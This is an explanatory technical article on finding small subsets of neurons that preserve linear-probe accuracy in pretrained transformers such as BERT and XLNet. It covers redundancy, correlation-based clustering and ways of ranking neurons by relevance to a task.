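# Finding small sets of neurons that preserve probe accuracy in pretrained transformers

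## What does it mean for a few neurons to preserve a probe's accuracy?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually train one to find out whether those numbers carry some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Language models produce thousands of these numbers, called neurons, for every word, and a probe often does nearly as well with a few percent of them as with all of them. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured this on two language models, BERT and XLNet, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. On each of eleven tasks, a probe needed fewer than 8% of a model's neurons to reach at least 97% of the score it reached with the full set.

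Small subsets of neurons are useful in practice because a classifier with fewer inputs takes less memory and is faster to train and run. In a trial with 100,000 words, Dalvi and colleagues cut the running time of a classifier on BERT's activations from 50 seconds to 10. Such subsets also bear on a scientific question. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) ask whether a given piece of knowledge is stored in a few neurons or spread over many, and how often it is repeated. Ten neurons could suffice for a task because the model stores the relevant information only in those ten, or because the information is in nearly all of its neurons, and the classifier's accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

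### Layers, activations and two senses of "neuron"

BERT and XLNet are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier blocks have written. (This leaves out normalization. BERT rescales the vector after each addition.)

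BERT-base, the smaller version of the model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each feed-forward block expands this vector to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

Researchers use "neuron" to mean two different things. For Dalvi and colleagues, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, so BERT-base has 768 per layer. They count the embeddings as a layer, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. In work on large language models since about 2023, a neuron is usually a hidden unit inside the feed-forward block. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and record each unit's value just after the nonlinear function. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons, none of which are among the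 9,984 layer-output coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no strong reason in advance to expect coordinate 300 of a layer's output to mean anything by itself. There is more reason to expect a feed-forward neuron to have an individual role, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

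### How a probe works

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally describes the procedure. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained model *f*, runs labelled text through it, and records the activations at some layer *l*, written *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* for input *x*. The researcher then trains a separate classifier *g* to predict the label *z* from those activations, and tests *g* on text it was not trained on.

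A linear probe is the simplest useful choice of *g*. For each possible label, it multiplies every activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It predicts the label with the highest total. With 9,984 neurons and the 44 part-of-speech tags of the 2020 study, the probe has 439,296 weights. Dalvi and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a mild penalty on large weights.

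The probe is kept simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the property itself from other information in the activations, and its accuracy would then reflect the classifier more than the model. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who also trained probes on random labels assigned to word types. A probe that learns these labels well is memorizing. The gap in accuracy between real and random labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. Even so, an accurate linear probe shows only that the property can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it, which Belinkov counts as a main limitation of probing.

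Full-set accuracy is the accuracy of a probe trained on all available neurons. Dalvi and colleagues call it the "oracle", but a probe using fewer neurons can exceed it. On one XLNet task, the probe scored 87.4% with all 9,984 neurons and 88.0% with 20. A classifier with many weights and limited data can fit chance patterns in its training set, so removing inputs sometimes improves its accuracy.

### The problem, and why nobody solves it exactly

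Number the neurons from 1 to 9,984 and call the full set *N*. For any subset *S*, write *h<sub>S</sub>* for the part of the activation vector that belongs to *S*, the notation of Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Let Acc(*S*) be the test accuracy of a fresh probe trained on *h<sub>S</sub>* alone. Given a share *t*, the task is to

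> find the smallest *S* such that Acc(*S*) ≥ *t* · Acc(*N*).

Dalvi and colleagues set *t* to 0.97 in their main analysis of individual tasks, which can allow a large relative increase in errors. For example, BERT's full-set accuracy on part-of-speech tagging was 95.7%, so a subset passes at 92.8%, even though its error rate is two thirds higher (7.2% rather than 4.3%).

Leaving neurons out of *S* removes them only from the probe's input. The language model still computes all 9,984 values, and its later layers still use them. The definition requires retraining the probe on *S*, so its weights can adjust to the neurons that remain. When Dalvi and colleagues write that most neurons "can be removed", they mean removed from the probe's input. Acc(*S*) does not measure how BERT would behave without those neurons.

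An exhaustive search would train a probe on every subset of neurons. There are 2<sup>9,984</sup> subsets, a number with 3,006 digits. Even with the size fixed at ten neurons, there are about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, note that choosing the best subset of inputs is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method always finds the answer in a time that grows only moderately with the number of inputs.

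As a partial exception, Gurnee and colleagues selected small subsets of feed-forward neurons with an optimization algorithm that can prove its choice is the best of its size. The proof covers only the neurons that remained after a quick filter discarded unpromising ones, and it applies only to the fit to the training data.

Other researchers approximate the smallest set. Dalvi and colleagues rank the neurons by estimated relevance, train probes on progressively more neurons from the top of the list, and stop when a probe reaches the required accuracy. They call the result a "minimal set", but "sufficient subset" is a safer name because a smaller combination they never tested may do equally well. Their counts are best read as upper bounds on the true minimum.

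### Duplicates and irrelevant neurons

A probe can do without a neuron if another neuron already supplies the same information or if the neuron has nothing to do with the task. Imagine a model with four neurons and a task of sorting words into four equally common classes: singular nouns, plural nouns, singular verbs and plural verbs. Neuron A is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. Neuron B always equals A. Neuron C is 1 for plurals and 0 for singulars. Neuron D is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the word.

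| Neurons in the probe's input | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| D | 25% |
| A, or B, or both | 50% |
| C | 50% |
| A and C, or B and C | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

Two subsets of two neurons are sufficient, and no smaller subset is, so even a perfect search would not find a unique smallest subset.

General redundancy is overlap between neurons that one can measure from their activations alone, without task labels. Here, A and B overlap in this way. Clustering, which detects only this kind of overlap, would drop A or B and keep the other three neurons, including the useless D. Task-specific redundancy covers every neuron that the probe for a given task doesn't need, which here means D and either A or B. It changes with the task. If the probe only has to tell nouns from verbs, it doesn't need C either and a single neuron is enough, though A and B overlap as much as before.

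Dalvi and colleagues explicitly count irrelevant neurons as redundant in their task-specific analysis. Their figure of at least 92% redundant neurons for any given task therefore doesn't measure duplication. It would be the same if most of those neurons held unique information about something else.

The relationships among real neurons are less clear-cut than those among A, B, C and D. Guyon and Elisseeff show that perfectly correlated inputs are redundant, but that near-copies may not be. In one of their examples, two inputs carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise. A classifier would be right about 84% of the time with either input alone and about 92% with both, because the noise partly averages out. They also construct an input that is useless by itself but improves accuracy when combined with another. This can happen when it carries the same noise that contaminates a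 useful input, so that a classifier can subtract one from the other. Whether a neuron is dispensable therefore depends on which others remain, and testing single neurons in isolation cannot determine this.

### The models and tasks of the 2020 study

Dalvi and colleagues used BERT-base and XLNet-base, which have the same number of neurons but learned from text in different ways. BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens, which made up 15% of each passage. XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) learned to predict tokens one after another in a random order, so the context for a prediction can include words on both sides without any blanks in the text. A pattern that appears in both models is less likely to be a quirk of one training method.

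Four of the eleven tasks ask for a label on every word. Sajjad and colleagues illustrate them with the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", and the word "the" is enough to show the differences:

| Task | What the label describes | Possible labels | Label of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (POS) | Grammatical category | 44 | DT, a determiner |
| Semantic tagging (SEM) | Contribution to meaning | 73 | DEF, definite |
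| Chunking | Place within a phrase | 22 | B-NP, begins a noun phrase |
| CCG supertagging | How the word combines with its neighbours | 1,272 | NP/N, takes a noun and yields a noun phrase |

For these tasks, the probe's input comes from the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Dalvi and colleagues trained the probe on about 150,000 tokens per task. When the model split a word into pieces, they used the activations of the last piece.

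The other seven tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and require one answer per sentence or pair of sentences. The task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, whether one text follows from another (MNLI and RTE), or whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). STS-B requires a similarity rating instead of a class, so "accuracy" is a loose word for its score. The training sets range from 2,490 examples for RTE to 392,702 for MNLI.

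A sentence-level probe needs one vector for the whole input. BERT puts a special marker, [CLS], in front of every text, and the vector at that position serves as a summary. But Devlin and colleagues warn that it is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means continuing to train all of the model's weights on labelled examples of one task, so each task gets a separate model. Dalvi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned before taking the [CLS] activations.

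The sentence-level results come from models already fine-tuned to predict the same labels as the probe. Fine-tuning attaches a linear classifier to the final [CLS] vector and adjusts the whole network until that classifier works. A linear probe on the same vector then performs the task the network was just optimized for. Ten of BERT's neurons suffice for QQP under these conditions, which is much less surprising than it would be in a model that had not been trained on the task.

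Using the [CLS] position also guarantees that some neurons are irrelevant. In BERT's embedding layer, all 768 [CLS] neurons, nearly 8% of the total, have the same values for every text, because the symbol and its position never change and the attention blocks have not yet added information from the other words. A probe trained on these neurons alone scored 50.9% on SST-2, about chance for two classes, and 52.7% on RTE. A probe trained on the full set scored only 69.7% on RTE, so a probe that receives no information about the text can reach three quarters of the accuracy a subset has to "preserve" on that task.

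## How does clustering find neurons that duplicate each other?

Clustering groups neurons that behave alike across a text, without using task labels. A researcher can then keep one neuron from each group and test a probe on those alone. Dalvi and colleagues applied this to all 9,984 layer-output neurons in each of two models, BERT and XLNet. They call the method correlation clustering, a name computer scientists also use for a different, graph-partitioning problem.

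### From activations to clusters

The method starts from a long record of activations. Dalvi and colleagues ran each model on the development portion of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. This portion has roughly 44,000 tokens, so every neuron gets a list of about 44,000 values. For two neurons *x* and *y*, with values *x<sub>t</sub>* and *y<sub>t</sub>* on token *t* and means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the Pearson correlation is

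> *r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ (*x<sub>t</sub>* − *x̄*)(*y<sub>t</sub>* − *ȳ*) / √( Σ (*x<sub>t</sub>* − *x̄*)² · Σ (*y<sub>t</sub>* − *ȳ*)² )

The Pearson correlation between two neurons is 1 when their activations rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. With 9,984 neurons, there are about 50 million correlations to compute.

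Dalvi and colleagues turn each correlation into a distance, 1 − |*r*|. They take the absolute value because two perfectly anticorrelated neurons carry the same information. Suppose *y* = 3 − 2*x*, so that *r* = −1. A linear probe that gives *x* the weight *w* can instead give *y* the weight −*w*/2, adjust its constant, and make the same predictions. A probe can compensate for any difference in scale or offset in this way, and Pearson correlation ignores those differences too.

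In agglomerative clustering, every neuron starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the mean distance over all pairs made of one neuron from each cluster. Merging stops when the closest two clusters are further apart than a threshold *c*, which the researcher sets between 0 and 1. A higher threshold gives fewer, larger clusters. Dalvi and colleagues then choose one neuron at random from each cluster and train new probes on the chosen neurons. They also tried k-means and DBSCAN, two other standard clustering algorithms, and saw no noticeable difference in the clusters.

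To illustrate the procedure, suppose five neurons have correlations *r*(1, 2) = 0.95, *r*(1, 3) = −0.90, *r*(2, 3) = −0.85 and *r*(4, 5) = 0.40, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.

| Merge | Average distance | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 3 with {1, 2} | (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125 | 3 |
| 4 with 5 | 0.60 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} with {4, 5} | 1.00 | 1 |

At *c* = 0.3 the algorithm stops at three clusters: {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}. At *c* = 0.7 it also merges 4 with 5, leaving two clusters. Without the absolute value, neuron 3 would be 1.90 away from neuron 1 and would stay in its own cluster.

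Average linkage keeps the mean distance between neurons in a cluster at or below *c*, but individual pairs can be farther apart. In the example, a threshold of 0.13 puts neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the same cluster even though 2 and 3 are 0.15 apart. Dalvi and colleagues describe *c* as controlling the maximum distance between any two points in a cluster, but that is true of complete linkage, which merges clusters by their largest pairwise distance, and not of average linkage.

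### How many neurons BERT's probes can lose

The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over the eleven tasks. The second column shows the lowest average correlation, ignoring sign, at which two clusters can merge.

| Threshold *c* | Lowest correlation at a merge | Neurons kept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
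| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1,050 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 659 | 72.5% |

Accuracy hardly changes until *c* = 0.7, where clustering has removed 85% of the neurons. The paper's headline claim that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant comes from this result.

At *c* = 0.7, two neurons can end up in the same cluster with a correlation of only 0.3, which means a linear function of one accounts for 9% (0.3 squared) of the other's variance. The 85% figure therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the neurons are near-copies. If "near-copy" means a correlation of at least 0.9, the relevant row is *c* = 0.1, where clustering removes 19% of the neurons. At *c* = 0.3 it removes about half.

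Accuracy holds up at *c* = 0.7 even though the surviving neuron carries little information about the ones it replaces. The other survivors may jointly supply what was lost, or the tasks may not need it. Clustering doesn't use labels, but the test of whether a threshold is acceptable does, so the 85% reflects both overlap between neurons and irrelevance to these eleven tasks. Dalvi and colleagues also didn't compare their clustered subsets with random subsets of the same size, so the flat accuracy alone doesn't show that clustering was a good way to choose which neurons to discard.

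The average combines very different results for two types of task. At *c* = 0.7, clustering keeps about 790 of BERT's neurons on each of the four word-labelling tasks, a 92% reduction, and between 1,404 and 2,315 on the sentence-level tasks, a reduction of 77% to 86%. The number of clusters varies from task to task, which suggests that Dalvi and colleagues repeated the clustering on each task's own activations. They would have needed to for the sentence-level tasks, since each has its own fine-tuned model.

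The loss of accuracy also varies by task. At *c* = 0.9, part-of-speech tagging still reaches 95.6% with 443 neurons, compared with 95.7% with all of them. Sentiment classification drops from 90.5% to 56.5%, and the sentence-similarity score from 89.5% to 32.5%. The drop in the last row of the table comes almost entirely from the sentence-level tasks.

Clustering improves probe accuracy on three of the word tasks. Accuracy on CCG supertagging rises from 89.8% to 91.6% at *c* = 0.7. The CCG probe has more than 12 million weights when it uses the full set of neurons, so overfitting is a likely reason for the difference.

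### Is XLNet more redundant than BERT?

Dalvi and colleagues report an even larger reduction for XLNet, removing 92% of its neurons at *c* = 0.7 with no loss of accuracy. Their detailed results don't support the comparison with BERT, because XLNet's average neuron count (830) covers only the four word-labelling tasks, while BERT's (1,488) covers all eleven tasks. The accuracy reported with XLNet's count is also an average over all eleven.

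Averaging the individual task counts in the same way for both models removes the difference:

| Neurons kept at *c* = 0.7 | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four word tasks | 792 | 830 |
| Mean of the seven sentence tasks | 1,885 | 1,906 |
| Mean of all eleven tasks | 1,488 | 1,514 |
| Reduction over all eleven tasks | 85% | 85% |

I calculated the XLNet means over seven and eleven tasks from the published counts; Dalvi and colleagues don't report them. The same calculation gives XLNet slightly more clusters than BERT at every other threshold, for example 5,194 against 4,935 at *c* = 0.3. By this measure XLNet is, if anything, marginally less redundant, but the difference is so small that I wouldn't rank the two models or choose between them for compression on this evidence alone.

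### Where the duplicates are

Dalvi and colleagues looked at which layers each cluster's neurons came from, using *c* = 0.3 to focus on the most similar neurons. About 95% of clusters lay within one layer or in neighbouring layers. They concluded that reducing the width of layers might be a better way to shrink a model than removing whole layers.

The 95% figure isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it combines duplicates within a layer with duplicates in adjacent layers. If the duplicates are within a layer, the layer is wider than it needs to be. If they are in adjacent layers, the second layer largely repeats the first, and the natural response would be to remove layers. The figure may also include clusters of a single neuron, which lie within one layer by definition, and in that case part of it describes neurons with no close duplicate.

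The cluster counts on word tasks hint at duplication between layers. These are the counts for part-of-speech tagging:

| Threshold *c* | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,215 | 1,754 |
| 0.6 | 876 | 1,090 |
| 0.7 | 792 | 833 |
| 0.8 | 764 | 773 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 470 |

Both columns fall quickly, level off near 768, the width of a layer, and then fall again. One would expect this plateau if a typical cluster contained the same coordinate from every layer, such as coordinate 300 of the embedding, coordinate 300 of layer 1, and so on. That would give 768 clusters of 13 neurons each.

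The architecture makes this plausible because, apart from normalization, a residual stream coordinate's value after a block is its old value plus an update. If the update is independent of the old value and has a quarter of its variance, the old and new values have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Correlations would weaken over many layers, which would explain why clusters at *c* = 0.3 span only nearby layers and only looser thresholds join them into long chains.

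This is an interpretation of the counts, which Dalvi and colleagues did not test. A direct test would count how often the members of a cluster have the same coordinate number. Their probes on single layers are consistent with this interpretation. The 768 neurons of BERT's layer 6 reach 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging and 91.6% on CCG supertagging, while the 792 neurons left after clustering at *c* = 0.7 reach 96.2% and 91.6%. On these tasks, clustering the whole network does no better than using layer 6 alone.

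Larger models also show some evidence of continuity between layers. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) analyzes the residual stream in the upper half of OLMo-2, an open language model with 64 layers. For each input, it compares the vectors at different depths and measures how many independent directions they span. Three or four directions dominated, and the largest had a normalized weight of 0.65, compared with 0.17 for the next. This supports the idea that later layers largely repeat earlier ones, but it doesn't establish that individual coordinates would cluster, because the analysis compares whole vectors for one input at a time.

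The embedding layer's 768 [CLS] neurons may also have distorted the sentence-level results. They are constant, so their variance is zero and *r* is undefined. If the clustering code treated them as uncorrelated with everything, each would remain a separate cluster at any threshold below 1. The published counts fit this closely. At *c* = 0.9, none of the fourteen combinations of model and sentence task keeps fewer than 778 neurons, although the word tasks go as low as 357. BERT's 778 neurons on sentiment classification would then be 768 constants and 10 neurons that vary, which would also explain the accuracy of 56.5%. If so, the true reduction on sentence tasks is larger than reported. At *c* = 0.7, BERT would keep an average of 1,117 varying neurons on them rather than 1,885.

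### What correlations between pairs miss

A neuron can be redundant without resembling any other single neuron. Suppose sixteen neurons are independent and have equal variance, and a seventeenth is their sum. A linear probe doesn't need the seventeenth, since it can add up the others. But the sum's correlation with each of the sixteen is only 1/√16 = 0.25, a distance of 0.75, so clustering at *c* = 0.7 keeps all seventeen. The number of clusters can therefore overstate how many neurons a probe needs.

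*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for structure shared by many neurons using independent component analysis, an alternative to clustering that neuroscientists apply to brain scans. It treats the recorded activations as mixtures of underlying signals that are as statistically independent as possible. The neurons with large weights on one signal form a group. A neuron can belong to several groups, whereas clustering assigns each neuron to exactly one.

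Clustering can also make the opposite mistake and discard a neuron that a probe needs, because even very highly correlated inputs can complement each other. In an example adapted from Guyon and Elisseeff, the label *z* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *s* is a normally distributed signal with variance 1, independent of the label. One neuron has the value 0.1*z* + *s* and the other 0.1*z* − *s*. Their correlation is −0.98, so almost any threshold would merge them. Yet a probe can read the label perfectly from their sum, which is 0.2*z*, while a probe using either neuron alone would be right about 54% of the time.

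Pearson correlation mostly reflects whatever makes neurons vary most, which may not be what a task depends on, so clustering can discard a neuron that the task needs. Accuracy stayed stable up to *c* = 0.7, which suggests that such losses were rare or that other neurons made up for them. These results don't show whether the same is true for tasks that Dalvi and colleagues didn't try, and a researcher who clusters neurons before ranking them can't recover one that clustering removed.

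Such a pair provides what information theory calls synergy, meaning information available only from both members together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy and redundancy separately, but between units much larger than neurons. These units are attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) or, in a DeepSeek model, whole groups of feed-forward neurons. The analysis also reduces each unit's output vector to its length before comparing units. It is unclear whether separating synergy from redundancy is practical for 50 million pairs of neurons.

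### Clustering in larger models

Researchers have since applied similar measures to larger models, mostly to feed-forward neurons and for other purposes. The type of neuron matters if much of BERT's redundancy comes from the residual stream carrying each coordinate's value from layer to layer. A feed-forward neuron's value isn't carried into a corresponding neuron in the next layer, so feed-forward neurons in different layers have no comparable reason to correlate.

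Singh and Sajjad (2025) follow the 2020 study most directly in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and they suspected the rounding would make more neurons behave identically. They recorded feed-forward activations in the first, middle and last layers of several models and counted a pair within a layer as redundant if |*r*| exceeded 0.8. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the full-precision version had more correlated pairs than the quantized ones. In Llama-2-7B, quantization made little difference. The 0.8 threshold is much stricter than the 0.3 used for BERT's 85% figure, and a count of pairs isn't a count of removable neurons, so their results can't confirm or refute that figure.

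High correlations occur in newer models. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 22 feed-forward neurons chosen by a probe in Gemma 3 4B had absolute correlations above 0.7 with other inputs to that probe.

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, use the same distance, 1 − |*r*|, to test whether neurons that strongly affect the prediction of rare words act together. They report that these neurons, in the last feed-forward block of the Pythia models, tend to be active with one another and not with the rest. Their clusters aren't directly comparable to BERT's because they used Ward linkage, which merges the clusters that would cause the smallest increase in spread within a cluster. Their cut at 0.5 therefore doesn't mean an average correlation of 0.5.

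Other work clusters neurons to reduce the computation a model needs. It converts an ordinary feed-forward block into a "mixture of experts" by dividing its neurons into groups, called experts, and computing only some of the groups for each token. If the model runs *k* of *E* equally sized experts, it computes *k*/*E* of the neurons. *DOT-MoE* (2026) distinguishes earlier methods that cluster neurons by input weights, assuming that neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs, from those that cluster neurons by recorded activations. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) and *ExpertWeaver* (2026) both use activation patterns, and both separate a shared expert from the experts that run only for some tokens. *ExpertWeaver*'s shared expert contains the most consistently active neurons.

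However, two neurons that are active on the same inputs belong in the same expert even if they contribute different things and so aren't duplicates, because the model will need both at the same time. These methods keep every neuron and save computation by skipping groups, whereas Dalvi and colleagues keep one neuron per group and remove the others from the probe's input.

Similar activations are one possible criterion for duplication. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead group neurons by their estimated effect on the model's output. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they multiplied every feed-forward neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's preferred next token, which estimates how much the neuron influenced that prediction. They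 recorded the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a graph algorithm to find tightly linked groups.

The six neurons in one group, each in a different layer from layer 2 to layer 14, make the model favour words starting with a vowel after "an". To test how far the neurons could replace each other, Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all other feed-forward neurons in those six layers and then removed members of the group in every combination. They measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any single neuron removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

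Each of the six is redundant in that sense, although they are spread over layers much further apart than the neurons in most of BERT's clusters. But they aren't interchangeable. Keeping only the most effective neuron, in layer 14, gave a divergence of 0.68, so a rule that kept one member at random would do worse five times out of six. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, has hardly any such redundancy, since removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

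## How are neurons ranked by their relevance to a task?

Clustering removes neurons that resemble other neurons, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones matter for a task. Ranking neurons by relevance requires the task's labels. Researchers have estimated relevance from the weights of a trained probe, from how much adding a neuron improves a probe, and from average activations without any probe. Apart from some recent work on feed-forward neurons, the studies below rank coordinates of a layer's output.

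### Ranking by the weights of a linear probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced linguistic correlation analysis, the ranking method that the 2020 study later applied to BERT and XLNet. They developed it on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. For each word, they recorded the activation vector *z* and trained logistic regression to predict the word's label. If *θ<sub>l</sub>* is the vector of weights for label *l*, the probe gives that label the probability

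> *P*(*l* | *z*) = exp(*θ<sub>l</sub>* · *z*) / Σ<sub>*l′*</sub> exp(*θ<sub>l′</sub>* · *z*)

Training minimizes the sum

> −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*l<sub>i</sub>* | *z<sub>i</sub>*) + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ |*θ*| + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ *θ*²

over all words *i* and all weights. The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The L1 penalty, *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ |*θ*|, and the L2 penalty, *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ *θ*², both discourage large weights, but in different ways.

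Shrinking a weight *w* by a small amount *δ* lowers the L1 penalty by *λ*<sub>1</sub>*δ*, however small the weight already is. A neuron therefore keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds, and most weights end up at or near zero. The same change lowers the L2 penalty by about 2*λ*<sub>2</sub>|*w*|*δ*, which approaches zero as *w* does, so the L2 penalty shrinks large weights but rarely eliminates small ones.

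The L2 penalty favors spreading weight across neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is *λ*<sub>1</sub> whether one copy has all the weight or each has half, so it doesn't determine how the weight is split, which is one cause of the instability that a later section examines. The L2 penalty is *λ*<sub>2</sub> if one copy has all the weight and *λ*<sub>2</sub>/2 if each has half. With both penalties, the probe puts little or no weight on most neurons but tends to keep groups of correlated ones together. Dalvi and colleagues wanted this combination because they expected some properties to be concentrated in single neurons and others to be spread over groups.

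The strength of the penalties directly affects the ranking. On English part-of-speech tagging, the probe scored 94.0% without penalties. Setting *λ*<sub>1</sub> to 0.001 reduced the score to 82.8%, while setting *λ*<sub>2</sub> to 0.001 reduced it only to 93.7%. Setting both to 0.00001, the chosen value, gave 93.4%.

To rank neurons for a single label, one sorts them by the absolute value of their weights. A task with 44 labels produces 44 such lists, which the method merges as follows:

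1. Choose a small percentage *p*.
2. For each label, take the top neurons that together hold *p* percent of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Add these neurons to the overall ranking, unless they are already in it.
4. Increase *p* and repeat until it reaches 100.

Antverg and Belinkov criticize the merging step because they found that it takes equally many neurons from each label. If one of two labels has ten important neurons and the other has two, the first ten places include three unimportant ones. They instead sort neurons by their mean absolute weight across labels, which worked better in their early experiments. The published procedure uses shares of weight, not equal counts, so their objection may apply more to the code than to the paper. But shares can have a related problem when no neuron predicts a label well, because the label's weight may be spread over hundreds of neurons,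 many of which would enter the ranking before *p* reaches even 10.

This method takes little compute because it trains only one probe. Its main weakness is that a neuron's weight doesn't directly measure the neuron's information. If a neuron's activations are doubled, the probe needs only half the weight, so the neuron drops in the ranking even though its information is unchanged. Rescaling all neurons to the same variance fixes this, but correlations between neurons still affect the weights.

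Dalvi and colleagues' original tests showed that the ranking was informative. When they kept only the top 10% of a translation model's neurons and set the rest to zero, the probe they had already trained scored 69.8% on English part-of-speech tagging, versus 15.8% with the bottom 10%. When they trained a new probe on each subset, the scores were 89.1% and 80.6%. Retraining closes most of the gap, so a high score from a retrained probe is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

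### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

A more direct approach is to choose neurons by how well a probe performs with them. A greedy search finds the best single neuron, then the neuron that helps most alongside it, and so on. This is slow with an ordinary probe, because choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one BERT layer means training 37,175 probes, with 768 for the first choice, 767 for the second, and one fewer for each choice after that.

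Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid the retraining by using a different kind of probe. For each label *v*, such as past tense, they assume that the activation vectors follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean *μ<sub>v</sub>* and covariance matrix *Σ<sub>v</sub>*. If *p*(*v*) is the frequency of the label, Bayes' rule gives

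> *P*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v*) 𝒩(*h*; *μ<sub>v</sub>*, *Σ<sub>v</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*v′*</sub> *p*(*v′*) 𝒩(*h*; *μ<sub>v′</sub>*, *Σ<sub>v′</sub>*)

To get a probe for a subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from each mean vector and their rows and columns from each covariance matrix. For example, a probe for neurons 1 and 3 out of three keeps the means *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>3</sub>, the variances *σ*<sub>11</sub> and *σ*<sub>33</sub>, and the covariance *σ*<sub>13</sub>. This works because any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with those same parameters. A single fit therefore provides a probe for each of the 2<sup>768</sup> subsets.

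A covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries, often far more than the number of examples of a label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore use a prior that pulls the covariances between different neurons towards zero. At each step, the greedy search adds the neuron that most increases the log-probability of the correct labels on held-out text.

They applied the method to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They used the final layer of multilingual BERT (M-BERT) and, for comparison, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. On average, about 35 of M-BERT's 768 neurons were enough to reach what they call a reasonable amount of information, compared with about 10 for fastText. Two M-BERT neurons largely separated English present from past tense.

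Adding neurons beyond roughly 35 stopped helping much. That figure is not the size at which a subset passes a fixed threshold, such as the 97% of full-set accuracy in the 2020 study. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also found that using the full vector instead of 50 neurons improved accuracy little or not at all, though this could be partly because a Gaussian probe performs poorly with 768 inputs.

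They prefer to measure mutual information (how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label) because accuracy can mislead when one label is very common. For Latin, the probe's average accuracy was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common label also gave slightly over 65%. The normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), was about 0.

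Real activations often aren't Gaussian. Adding a neuron can't reduce the true mutual information, but the estimate often fell after a certain number of neurons because the probe modelled some of them badly. The greedy search may therefore never select an informative neuron with an unusual distribution. It can also miss a pair of neurons that are useful only together, since neither improves the probe by itself.

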